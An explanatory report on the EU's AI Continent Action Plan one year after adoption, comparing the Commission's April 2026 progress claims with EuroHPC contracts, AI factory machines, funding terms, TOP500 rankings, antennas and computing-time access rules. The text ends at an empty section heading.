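# The EU's AI Continent Action Plan after one year: AI factories, gigafactories and where the money comes from

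## What the Commission reported in April 2026

The AI Continent Action Plan is the European Union's strategy for expanding the computing power available for artificial intelligence in Europe and getting more companies and public bodies to use the technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted it on 9 April 2025 and issued a six-paragraph progress statement exactly one year later. The statement's figures are hard to judge without knowing what the computers are for, who buys them, and what the Commission originally promised.

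### The claims, pillar by pillar

The Commission's statement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles published in full as *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, reports progress on five pillars: infrastructure, data, talent, adoption and trustworthy AI.

Under infrastructure, the Commission counted 19 AI factories "deployed across its world-leading supercomputers". An AI factory is a centre built around a shared public supercomputer, where researchers and companies get computing time, data services, training and support. The Commission also counted 13 AI factory antennas, national support centres that have no large AI supercomputer of their own and give users remote access to a factory elsewhere. It described AI gigafactories as "coming soon". These are planned computing centres, mostly privately financed and several times larger than any AI factory. A separate Commission list of milestones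 includes 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 member states.

On data, the Commission pointed to its Data Union Strategy, which aims to make more data available for AI development across the bloc, and to the AI omnibus, a package meant to simplify rules and reduce compliance costs. The strategy dates from November 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026), and the omnibus was at that point a proposal. The talent pillar had one finished item, an office that opened in February 2026 to help information technology workers move between the EU and India. Work was "progressing" on an AI Skills Academy for specialised courses in generative AI and advanced computing.

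On the adoption of AI in industry and government, the Commission cited its Apply AI Strategy, "with €1 billion in funding calls already earmarked". It named a European network of medical screening centres that use AI and a "frontier AI grand challenge" as accompanying projects. The Commission said least about trustworthy AI. Its statement contains a general commitment to AI that is secure and in line with democratic values, but no new measure. The Brussels Times adds that the Commission has opened a service desk to help businesses apply the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems by level of risk.

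These claims differ in kind. Anyone can check that an office has opened, while a strategy the Commission has launched is a document. "Deployed" is the most ambiguous word in the text, because an AI factory can offer training and advice on an older supercomputer long before its new one arrives. The Commission did not publish an audit with the statement. Interoperable Europe's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan* (2026) names two reports published the same day, one on AI in public administrations and one on how scientific evidence has shaped EU policy on AI.

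### Why AI development needs its own chips

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of data for a particular job. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay the same while the computer calculates an output for each new input. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but a popular service gives so many answers that the total can be very large.

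Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplications and additions on huge tables of numbers, and most of these calculations can be done at the same time. Accelerators, which are usually graphics processors (GPUs), suit this work because they have thousands of simple units that do the same arithmetic simultaneously. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has far fewer units, each better at varied tasks that follow in sequence. AI computing clusters therefore do most of their calculations on accelerators, according to *GPU Clusters* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* includes Nvidia's A100, H100 and GB200 and Google's TPUs among its examples of these chips.

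Because the work divides so well, the number of chips in one place determines what a developer can attempt. A training run that would take a single accelerator 500 years would take 25,000 accelerators about a week, and 100,000 under two days, if the work split perfectly. Real clusters lose some of that gain because the chips must constantly exchange results, but this arithmetic is why European officials talk about their plans in tens of thousands of processors.

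A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents instead of just counting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this unit to state computing power as the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

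### EuroHPC, the body that buys the machines

The Commission buys supercomputers together with European countries through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a legal and funding body that the EU and a group of those countries created in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. High performance computing means work on supercomputers. The members pool their resources because of the cost. According to the European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, no single European country can develop world-class supercomputing alone.

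EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists representatives of the Commission and EuroHPC's 39 member countries: all 27 in the EU and 12 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Canada. The board makes strategic and funding decisions, including those on procurement. Three industry associations, for supercomputing, data and quantum technology, are private members of EuroHPC and advise it.

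The basic rule on money is that the states together put in at least as much as the EU. EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 was originally about €7 billion, of which the EU supplied €3 billion, the states another €3 billion and the private members €900 million, partly in kind. The ceiling has since gone up. Under the amended regulation, European Union law since January 2026, the EU may contribute up to €4.12 billion on condition that the states at least match it. A full EU contribution would thus mean more than €8.2 billion of public money. The EU's share comes from three existing programmes:

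| EU programme | What it funds | Maximum for EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe Programme | Digital infrastructure and skills | €2,142 million |
| Horizon Europe | Research and innovation | €1,660 million |
| Connecting Europe Facility | Cross-border networks | €320 million |

The matching rule applies to the total, and the split varies between groups of machines. Slides by EuroHPC JU show the EU paying exactly half of the €567.8 million for its exascale programme, which covers machines that perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. For mid-range machines and upgrades, the EU paid €53.6 million out of €153.1 million, or 35%. A country that hosts a smaller system can therefore expect most of the money to come from sources other than the EU, usually domestic ones. The same regulation extended EuroHPC's remit to gigafactories, where the EU's share is much smaller.

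### What the plan of April 2025 promised

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) reported that only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by 2024 and that the EU lagged behind the United States and China in data centre capacity. The EU also relied heavily on infrastructure located and controlled elsewhere, and permits to build a data centre in Europe often took more than 48 months. The Commission aimed to make the EU "a leading AI continent" and set out a long list of actions, nearly all with due dates.

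The European Commission's best-known promise concerned AI factories. The one-page summary of its *AI Continent Action Plan* set a target of at least 13 operational factories by 2026. The full text set a stricter target, with all selected factories and antennas "fully operational" by the end of 2025. The Commission had already chosen all 13 when it made the promise, seven after a first call that closed in November 2024 and six more in March 2025. A third call was open when the plan came out. Nine new supercomputers and one upgrade would more than triple EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI.

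The plan's bolder proposal was to build up to five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. It put the largest AI factory machines at up to 25,000, and argued that the next generation of leading models would need far more computing power than the factories could supply. The EuroHPC tender for the gigafactories was due in the last quarter of 2025.

Separately from the tripling at EuroHPC, the Commission wanted to at least triple the EU's total data centre capacity within five to seven years, by 2030 to 2032, and to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. Most of that capacity would be private cloud computing, which companies rent for fine-tuning and inference. The planned legislation for this, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is to speed up permits for efficient data centres and ease access to land, energy and finance.

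| Subject | Promise, April 2025 | Report, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | At least 13, fully operational by end of 2025 | 19 "deployed" |
| Antennas | Fully operational by end of 2025 | 13 |
| Gigafactories | Up to five; tender in Q4 2025 | "Coming soon"; 76 expressions of interest |
| Data centre capacity | At least tripled in five to seven years | No figure |
| Data | Data Union Strategy in Q3 2025 | Launched, in November 2025 |
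| Talent | AI Skills Academy in Q2 2025; first migration offices by 2026 | Academy in preparation; EU-India office open |
| Adoption | Apply AI Strategy in Q3 2025 | Strategy running; €1 billion in funding calls |
| Rules | AI Act Service Desk in July 2025 | Desk open; AI omnibus proposed |

The Commission exceeded its promised number of factories, with 19 instead of 13. But that figure counts the sites EuroHPC selected, including six from the third call, and doesn't show how many were fully operational, which is what the Commission had promised. It did less well on dates. The Data Union Strategy slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to November, and the Skills Academy, due in spring 2025, was still in preparation a year later. The gigafactory tender opened only on 30 July 2026, seven months after the end of the planned quarter, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches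 the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act was due by March 2026 and followed on 3 June, according to Open Future's timeline of the plan's progress, *AI Continent Action Plan*. Delays of a few months are common in EU lawmaking and not very significant in themselves. They matter more for the goal of tripling data centre capacity, because the Act is the Commission's main means of reaching it and the five-to-seven-year period has already begun.

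### Committed, earmarked and mobilised money

Official announcements about the plan contain sums from €1 billion to €200 billion, and much of the confusion about them comes from three words.

Committed money is money that someone has to pay under a signed contract or grant agreement. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* states that the EU and the participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to AI factories and antennas, although a press text is weaker evidence of a commitment than a signed contract. The Commission's one-page summary of the plan gives the factories a budget of €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, nearly four times as much. The figure is larger because, in the full plan, it covers both supercomputing infrastructure and AI factories, over a period that began three years before the AI factories initiative existed.

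The €1 billion for AI adoption is earmarked, meaning it has a purpose but no recipients yet. The Commission publishes calls, organisations compete for grants, and none has a claim to the money until it wins a grant and signs the agreement. The Brussels Times wrote of calls worth "up to" €1 billion, which is the safer wording because a call with too few good applicants may not spend its whole budget.

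The money the Commission aims to mobilise includes what it hopes others will invest. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched the InvestAI initiative in February 2025, the target was €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The July 2026 tender gave a higher figure for gigafactories, €30 billion for up to seven sites. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) breaks this down into up to €10 billion of EU and national money and a projected €20 billion from private investors. The EU's half of the public money could reach €5 billion if seven projects won and each drew the largest possible amount, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*, and the later payments depend on an EU long-term budget for 2028 to 2034 that the member states have yet to agree. Open Future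 puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion of the €30 billion.

There are therefore two separate sums of €1 billion. The first is earmarked in the Apply AI calls for organisations that develop or adopt AI applications, and critics describe it as repackaged from existing programmes. The second is the EU's initial payment for gigafactories, which EuroHPC will use to buy computing time once the sites are running. In articles from April 2026, "€1 billion for AI" refers to the first sum; in articles about the July 2026 tender, it usually refers to the second.

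## The 19 AI factories and their machines

EuroHPC publishes a notice when it selects a site, invites bids for a machine, signs a contract or inaugurates a system, so the claim of 19 deployed AI factories is fairly easy to check. By December 2026, three of the 19 were running a new machine or a new part of one. Six more were waiting for machines EuroHPC had ordered. EuroHPC had signed no contract for the other ten by the end of August.

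### What a site has to provide

To host an AI factory, a site needs a suitable computer, a data centre to put it in, and a team that helps companies use it.

EuroHPC buys the computer for most of the factories. Slides by EuroHPC's Lilit Axner (2026) list 15 factories that are to receive a new machine and one, in Barcelona, whose existing machine EuroHPC is upgrading. The other three rely on supercomputers that EuroHPC was acquiring anyway: JUPITER in Germany, DAEDALUS in Greece and Alice Recoque in France. EuroHPC owns the new machines, and national computing centres house and run them.

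The supercomputers need substantial data centres. The Barcelona centre can supply 20 megawatts of power and remove 17 megawatts of heat, according to EuroHPC JU's list of its supercomputers. LUMI, the current Finnish machine, covers about the area of a tennis court and weighs nearly 150 tonnes.

Companies deal with a factory's support service first. HammerHAI, the factory in Stuttgart, offers test access to its partners' computers, advice from AI specialists, training courses, and ready-to-use language models (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Italy's factory also helps users manage their data and check that they comply with Italian and European rules (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A host can start offering these services on an older computer or a partner's.

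### Three selection rounds

EuroHPC chose the first seven sites in December 2024, in Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden. DatacenterDynamics put the investment at €1.5 billion in national and EU money. EUbusiness reported that the seven factories would more than double EuroHPC's computing capacity. Five sites were to get new machines by the end of 2026. Spain would upgrade MareNostrum 5, and Greece would build its factory around DAEDALUS, which was already under construction.

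The second round followed in March 2025, with sites in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia. AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects Additional AI Factories to Strengthen Europe's AI Leadership* (2025) gave 2026 as the year of deployment. This round was much cheaper, at about €485 million in national and EU money, according to the European Commission. One likely reason is that the French and German factories use JUPITER and Alice Recoque, which have their own budgets.

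In October 2025 EuroHPC added AI factories in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania, and second sites in Poland and Spain. Subtracting the funding for the first two rounds from the official total of over €2.6 billion leaves roughly €600 million for this third round and the 13 antennas together.

Only part of that total is committed in the strict sense of a signed contract for a machine. By 31 August 2026 EuroHPC had signed six such contracts under the AI factories programme, all for sites from the first round:

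| Machine | Call for tenders | Contract | Total cost | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Spain | July 2025 | January 2026 | About €129 million | Installation from early 2026 |
| HammerHAI, Germany | April 2025 | March 2026 | €55 million | In operation in second half of 2026 |
| Mimer, Sweden | May 2025 | April 2026 | €29.8 million | Installation from 2026 |
| IT4LIA, Italy | October 2025 | April 2026 | €290 million | Installation under way in June 2026 |
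| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | February 2026 | July 2026 | €80 million | Launch at end of 2026 |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | May 2025 | August 2026 | €387.8 million | Open to users in 2027 |

The six contracts add up to about €972 million, a little over a third of the €2.6 billion. The EU pays half of each from its Digital Europe Programme, and the host country, sometimes with partner countries, pays the rest. Spain, Portugal and Türkiye, for example, share the other half of the Barcelona contract, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities* (2026). The €2.6 billion presumably also covers running costs and support staff, but the gap still means that most of the machines had not yet been bought.

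### The factories one by one

The 19 factories are in 16 member states, with two each in Germany, Poland and Spain. In the table, a dash marks a factory with no existing machine listed and no EuroHPC order for a new one by 31 August 2026.

| Country and factory | Machine | Accelerators | Main focus | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | | | |
| Finland, LUMI AI Factory | LUMI; LUMI-AI to follow | 11,912 AMD MI250X; AMD MI430X to follow | Manufacturing, health, communications | Running on existing machine; new one on order |
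| Germany, HammerHAI | Partners' machines; HammerHAI to follow | Nvidia GB200 to follow | Engineering, manufacturing, vehicles | Running on existing machines; new one on order |
| Greece, Pharos | DAEDALUS | Nvidia GH200, about 2,000 (estimate) | Health, culture and language, sustainability | New machine running |
| Italy, IT4LIA | Leonardo with LISA; IT4LIA to follow | 13,824 Nvidia A100-type, plus 1,328 in LISA; GB200 to follow | Farming, cybersecurity, climate, manufacturing | New partition running; new machine on order |
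| Luxembourg, L-AIF | MeluXina; MeluXina-AI to follow | Nvidia A100; 1,008 GPUs (GB200) to follow | Finance, space, cybersecurity, green economy | Running on existing machine; new one on order |
| Spain, BSC AI Factory | MareNostrum 5, with upgrade | 4,480 Nvidia H100; newer GPUs to follow | Health, climate, finance, energy, public sector | Running on existing machine; upgrade on order |
| Sweden, Mimer | Existing machines; Mimer to follow | 400 GPUs (GB200) to follow | Life sciences, materials, autonomous systems, gaming | Running on existing machines; new one on order |
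| **Second round** | | | | |
| Austria, AI:AT | New machine in Vienna | – | Ethical and practical AI | Tender closed April 2026 |
| Bulgaria, BRAIN++ | Discoverer; Discoverer++ to follow | 32 Nvidia H200 | Drug discovery, materials, climate | Tender closed June 2026 |
| France, AI Factory France | Alice Recoque | AMD MI430X | Climate, energy, materials, medicine | On order, due 2027 |
| Germany, JAIF | JUPITER | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Language models, climate, medicine, materials | New machine running |
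| Poland, PIAST | New machine | – | Health, cybersecurity, space, public sector | No order by end of August |
| Slovenia, SLAIF | Vega; new machine to follow | 240 Nvidia A100 | General | No order by end of August |
| **Third round** | | | | |
| Czechia, CZAI | Karolina; KarolAIna to follow | Nvidia A100 | AI adoption in Czechia | No order by end of August |
| Lithuania, LitAI | New machine | – | General | No order by end of August |
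| Netherlands, NLAIF | New machine | – | Moving research into industry and public services | Tender closed April 2026 |
| Poland, Gaia AI | New machine | – | AI adoption in Poland | No EuroHPC order by end of August |
| Romania, RO AI | New machine | – | Small and medium-sized companies | No order by end of August |
| Spain, 1HealthAI | New machine | – | Human, animal and environmental health | No order by end of August |

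EuroHPC may have signed further contracts in the autumn. Gaia AI is the least certain entry. BeBeez reported in a May 2026 headline that a Gaia AI supercomputer had launched in Kraków, but EuroHPC's count of six orders three months later doesn't include it, so Poland may have bought that machine separately.

### How far "deployed" holds up

When the Commission published its statement on 9 April 2026, JUPITER was the only new supercomputer in full service at an AI factory. DAEDALUS and the Italian upgrade were in progress. EuroHPC had also ordered Alice Recoque, the Barcelona upgrade and HammerHAI. The other 13 factories had neither a new EuroHPC machine nor a contract for one.

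Suppliers were still writing their bids for several machines on the anniversary. EuroHPC published the tender for the Dutch supercomputer, worth an estimated €64.1 million, on 11 March and closed it on 30 April, three weeks after the anniversary, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026). The tender for the machine in Vienna closed on 14 April (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Bids for Bulgaria's machine were originally due on 12 June, but Mercell's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of Discoverer++ AI Supercomputer* later listed the deadline as 26 June. Sweden came closest to meeting the anniversary date. An award notice in TED, the EU's register of public tenders, shows that EuroHPC concluded a contract with Bull on 13 April, four days late, for exactly the value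 of the Mimer machine.

The Commission has a fair case for calling the factories deployed if it means their services. The first-round factories in Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden have worked with companies since April 2025, and Mimer alone had supported more than 200 of them within a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). But the Commission wrote that the factories were deployed "across its world-leading supercomputers", which most readers would take as a claim about machines. Even the looser meaning is hard to apply to the third round. On 1 December 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* counted all 19 as established but still described what several third-round sites "will" do or aimed to do. EuroHPC's contract announcements more accurately describe it as "overseeing the implementation" of 19 factories.

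The original timetable has also slipped. The Commission promised fully operational factories by the end of 2025, but Cordova Morey's slides for the Commission describe them as becoming "gradually operational in 2026". HammerHAI, one of the quicker projects, took about 15 months from selection to contract and is due to start roughly two years after selection. LUMI-AI took 20 months to reach a contract and will take nearly three years to reach users. At those speeds, the third-round machines would start work between late 2027 and the second half of 2028.

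EuroHPC had to reject some applications for computing time, said its head of infrastructure, Evangelos Floros (Leo Marchandon, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*, Reuters). Floros thought the pressure on capacity would ease as more systems came online from late 2026.

The factories' machines also differ greatly in size. The Mimer machine will have 400 GPUs, according to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, while JUPITER has about 24,000. Mimer's chips are a generation newer and faster, but that makes up for only a small part of the sixtyfold difference in number. EuroHPC JU (2026) reports that Luxembourg's machine will have 1,008 GPUs and cost €80 million, including installation and maintenance. That is about €79,000 per GPU, and at that price the Dutch and Bulgarian budgets would buy around 800 and 700 GPUs respectively.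 Machines of this size are useful for fine-tuning a model or training a small one, but nobody will train a leading model on them.

Italy's new machine is clearly larger, though it is hard to tell by how much. EuroHPC advertises more than 160 exaflops of AI performance for it and over 20 for Luxembourg's, which uses the same type of Nvidia chip (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). That ratio suggests about 8,000 GPUs in Italy, but the price suggests around 3,700. The gap may well reflect a discount for a large order, but the two performance figures may also have been calculated differently, which is a reason to be careful with AI exaflops in press releases.

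### JUPITER

JUPITER is the only machine in the network close in size to a large commercial AI cluster of a few years ago. EuroHPC inaugurated it in September 2025 at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It is Europe's first exascale computer, and in November 2026 it ranked fifth in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

Nearly all its computing power comes from its Booster section. EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026) says the Booster has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 superchips, and Wikipedia's list of EuroHPC machines gives the exact number as 23,536. Each superchip combines a 72-core central processor with one H100-generation GPU, so the Booster amounts to about 24,000 H100-equivalents. This is in line with the figure of around 25,000 processors that the Commission uses for its largest AI factories. No other factory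 had a machine of this class in December 2026.

The chips exchange results over a fast network with four connections per node. The Booster drew 15.8 megawatts during its ranking test, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*. Warm water carries the heat away, and the designers planned for Jülich to use it in its campus buildings.

A second, much smaller section, the Cluster, is for programs that run poorly on GPUs. It uses the Rhea1 processor from the European chip designer SiPearl. The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany's Exascale "Jupiter" Supercomputer* reported that the chip was late and that the Cluster would reach only about 5 petaflops (0.005 exaflops) in the standard scientific test, half a percent of the Booster's performance. The Cluster matters more to Europe's attempt to design its own processors than to its AI capacity.

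The French cloud company OVHcloud told Reuters that it had completed the initial training of a foundation model, a general model that developers can later adapt to many tasks, on JUPITER. But EuroHPC planned the machine before the AI factories existed, and climate researchers, materials scientists and others also need it. Its 24,000 accelerators are therefore an upper limit on what AI developers could use at any one time.

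### LISA, LUMI-AI and Alice Recoque

Leonardo in Bologna dates from 2022 and has 13,824 A100-generation Nvidia GPUs. Its upgrade, LISA, adds a partition of 166 servers with eight GPUs each, 1,328 in all, for €50 million including operation and support. EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026) calls LISA the first EuroHPC partition designed from the start for AI. EuroHPC inaugurated LISA on 11 June 2026 and planned to open it to users that summer. It had entered the TOP500 by November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

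The three newly running systems, LISA, DAEDALUS and JUPITER, all began as purchases separate from the AI factories programme. EuroHPC invited bids for LISA in September 2024, three months before it selected Italy's factory. EuroHPC and the Greek operator GRNET inaugurated DAEDALUS on 19 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026), but it was under construction before Greece's factory existed. JUPITER is older still. In early December, EuroHPC's list of supercomputers gave no TOP500 rank for any of the five entirely new machines it had ordered for factories. EuroHPC says that all its operational supercomputers are in the ranking, so these five were probably not in regular service when the November edition came out.

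DAEDALUS is a mid-range machine. EuroHPC doesn't say how many chips it has, but its score of 85.7 petaflops in the ranking test suggests just under 2,000, since Sweden's Arrhenius scores 66.8 with 1,528 of the same GH200 superchips. Arrhenius is a general research computer, separate from the machine on order for the Mimer factory, although the same organisation runs both.

The largest order so far is LUMI-AI, the AI successor to Finland's LUMI. Like LUMI, it will be in Kajaani, a north-eastern town with cheap cooling and hydroelectric power. EuroHPC JU signed the €387.8 million contract with Bull, a French state-owned computer maker, on 31 August 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland are partners in the project. The machine will use AMD's MI430X accelerators, and EuroHPC expects it to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity. Reuters reports that it will start operating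 in the second half of 2027, well after the original deadline of the end of 2026.

Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale computer, is due in 2027 at a centre of the French atomic energy commission south of Paris. It will use the same AMD accelerators as LUMI-AI, four to a node. Each accelerator has 432 gigabytes of fast memory, more than five times as much as a standard H100, so developers can keep more of a large model on each chip and move less data between chips. The Netherlands and Greece are partners in the project. The Next Platform put its budget at €542 million, including the building, power and cooling. Unlike LUMI-AI, it has to serve both as a flagship for scientific simulation and as the main computer of an AI factory.

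### What a TOP500 rank measures

The Commission's phrase "world-leading supercomputers" relies on the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by LINPACK, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of simultaneous linear equations. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations. JUPITER's run had 22,536,192 equations, so it needed about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, which take a little over two hours at its measured speed of one exaflop.

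The test requires 64-bit arithmetic, which represents each number to about 16 significant digits. Scientists often need this precision. A climate simulation, for example, runs in many thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. Training an AI model needs far less precision because each adjustment to the parameters is only approximate anyway, and developers do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers use less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more of them per second.

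Leonardo reaches 241 petaflops on LINPACK, but EuroHPC gives it up to 10 exaflops in 16-bit AI arithmetic, about 40 times as much. The ratio varies from chip to chip, so a machine's LINPACK score can't simply be converted into AI capacity. For Italy's next machine, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood listed a planned 40 exaflops before the contract, on a version of LINPACK that allows lower precision. The contract announcement gives 160 exaflops, a theoretical peak for running trained models. Neither figure is comparable with JUPITER's one exaflop.

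LUMI-AI is the best example of how misleading a rank can be. It will have ten times LUMI's AI capacity but less than twice its capacity for traditional scientific computing, according to UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026). LUMI scores 380 petaflops, so LUMI-AI would probably score below 760 and rank behind JUPITER. For AI, however, LUMI-AI may well be ahead. JUPITER has about twice as many accelerators as LUMI, and each is roughly two and a half times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so it has about five times LUMI's AI capacity. If EuroHPC's "tenfold" refers to the same kind of arithmetic, LUMI-AI could have twice JUPITER's AI capacity.

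A supercomputer's rank also depends on what others build. Between September 2025 and November 2026, JUPITER fell from fourth to fifth, LUMI from ninth to eleventh and Leonardo from tenth to thirteenth, though none of them got slower. The list also includes only machines whose owners run LINPACK and submit the result. Many companies with large AI clusters never do, because the test takes up expensive computing time and gives their customers little useful information. Fifth place makes JUPITER one of the best scientific computers in the world, but the list leaves out many larger AI machines.

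## Antennas and access to computing time

EuroHPC has not chosen Latvia or Malta for an AI factory, but both have an antenna. A separate AI supercomputer for every small country would be hard to justify. With or without an antenna, the amount of computing time a company can get depends on EuroHPC's allocation rules and on how busy the machines are.

### What an antenna does

An antenna's staff advise companies, public bodies and researchers on algorithms, run training courses, help them find skilled people and arrange remote access to a partner factory's supercomputer. EuroHPC set out these duties in its call for proposals, reproduced by Ideal-ist, an advice network for applicants to EU research programmes. In EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), Lilit Axner presents antennas as a way to cover the whole EU without paying for "a dedicated supercomputer every time".

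The call for AI factory antennas opened on 9 April 2025, the day the action plan came out, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Antennas Call* (2025). The European Commission named the winners on 13 October in *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025). Seven are in member states (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six are in partner countries (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). The plan's deadline was the end of 2025, 11 weeks after that announcement, but the antennas, like the factories, were to start work gradually during 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026).

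Most antennas have one partner factory, but Ireland and Serbia have two each and Switzerland has three, according to EuroHPC JU:

| Factory | Antennas | Factory's machine, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, LUMI AI Factory | Iceland, Latvia, Switzerland | LUMI |
| Germany, JAIF | Belgium, Hungary | JUPITER |
| Germany, HammerHAI | United Kingdom | Partners' machines |
| Greece, Pharos | Cyprus, Malta, North Macedonia, Serbia | DAEDALUS |
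| Italy, IT4LIA | Serbia, Switzerland | Leonardo with LISA |
| Luxembourg, L-AIF | Ireland | MeluXina |
| France, AI Factory France | Ireland | Alice Recoque, due 2027 |
| Sweden, Mimer | Switzerland | Existing machines |
| Austria, AI:AT | Slovakia | None of its own yet |

Moldova has the thirteenth antenna. The pairings are unequal, since Belgium and Hungary are linked to the most powerful machine in the network, while Slovakia's partner in Vienna does not have a machine yet.

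Ireland's antenna costs €10 million, split equally between the EU and the Irish department for higher education and research, according to ICHEC's *The EU and Ireland's Department of FHERIS announce the AI Factory Antenna*. That is about a third of the price of Mimer, the cheapest supercomputer EuroHPC has ordered for a factory. If the other 12 antennas cost roughly as much as Ireland's, all 13 would cost about €130 million, or 5% of the €2.6 billion for factories and antennas.

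It is less clear what the money adds. Companies in all 13 countries could already apply for time on EuroHPC's older machines, because EuroHPC JU lists all 13 as eligible. Most of these countries also had a national advice centre for supercomputing. More than 30 such centres belong to a network called EuroCC, which slides from the Vienna Scientific Cluster (VSC) describe as the first point of contact for new users. An antenna adds staff who specialise in AI and a working relationship with a particular factory, but no extra GPUs.

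### One start-up's application

A hypothetical company in Riga with 12 employees that wants to adapt an openly available language model to Latvian legal documents would be eligible for computing time as a small company in an EU member state. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) also allows applications from companies in countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes. Universities and public authorities have to use a separate route, AI for Science.

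The company can ask Latvia's antenna, AIFA-LAT, for help. AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) reports that the antenna's partner is the LUMI factory, but the company applies to EuroHPC through a central website and can ask for time on another country's machine. It has to choose one machine and one of three access modes. The hours in the table come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), slides by the Czech supercomputing centre. A GPU hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.

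| | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Beginners and small tests | Companies used to supercomputers | Large training projects |
| GPU hours | 5,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 50,000 to 2.4 million |
| Duration | 1, 2 or 3 months | 1, 2 or 3 months | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Decision | 2 working days | 4 working days | 10 working days after a cut-off date, two of which fall in most months |
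| Selection | First come, first served | First come, first served | Experts judge innovation and impact |

The Riga company picks Playground. It describes its plans in a short form, and EuroHPC checks that the company is eligible and the work technically feasible. Applicants don't compete at this level, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, so a better proposal has no advantage over one that arrived earlier. If the tests go well, the company can move up. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers expert support from the chosen factory as well as the larger allocation. At the Large Scale level, companies that have won an accelerator award from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

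These waits are very short for a public supercomputer. A scientist who wants a large conventional allocation waits four to six months for peer review, and an AI for Science applicant waits about one month. But the short waits cover only the time to approval, not the wait for a cut-off date or the time a job then spends in the machine's queue.

The hours are free for small and medium-sized AI companies, including start-ups. Larger companies pay per use, according to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, an entry in a grants database that reproduces EuroHPC's call. Granted values a 50,000-hour allocation at about $150,000, or $3 per GPU hour, which makes a Playground grant worth around $15,000. The grant includes no cash, so the company has to pay its own engineers and find its own data. In return, it must acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications,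 contribute to publicity events and submit a final report. Large Scale users must also submit a progress report.

The upper limit for Large Scale grants varies by machine and seems to have risen. In Granted's copy of the 2026 call, a project can request up to 4,644,864 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 but use no more than 339,000 a month. At that rate the full amount would take almost 14 months, but no grant lasts longer than 12, so a project can use at most about 4.1 million hours. The monthly limit is equivalent to 464 GPUs running continuously, about a tenth of the machine's 4,480.

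### What the hours buy

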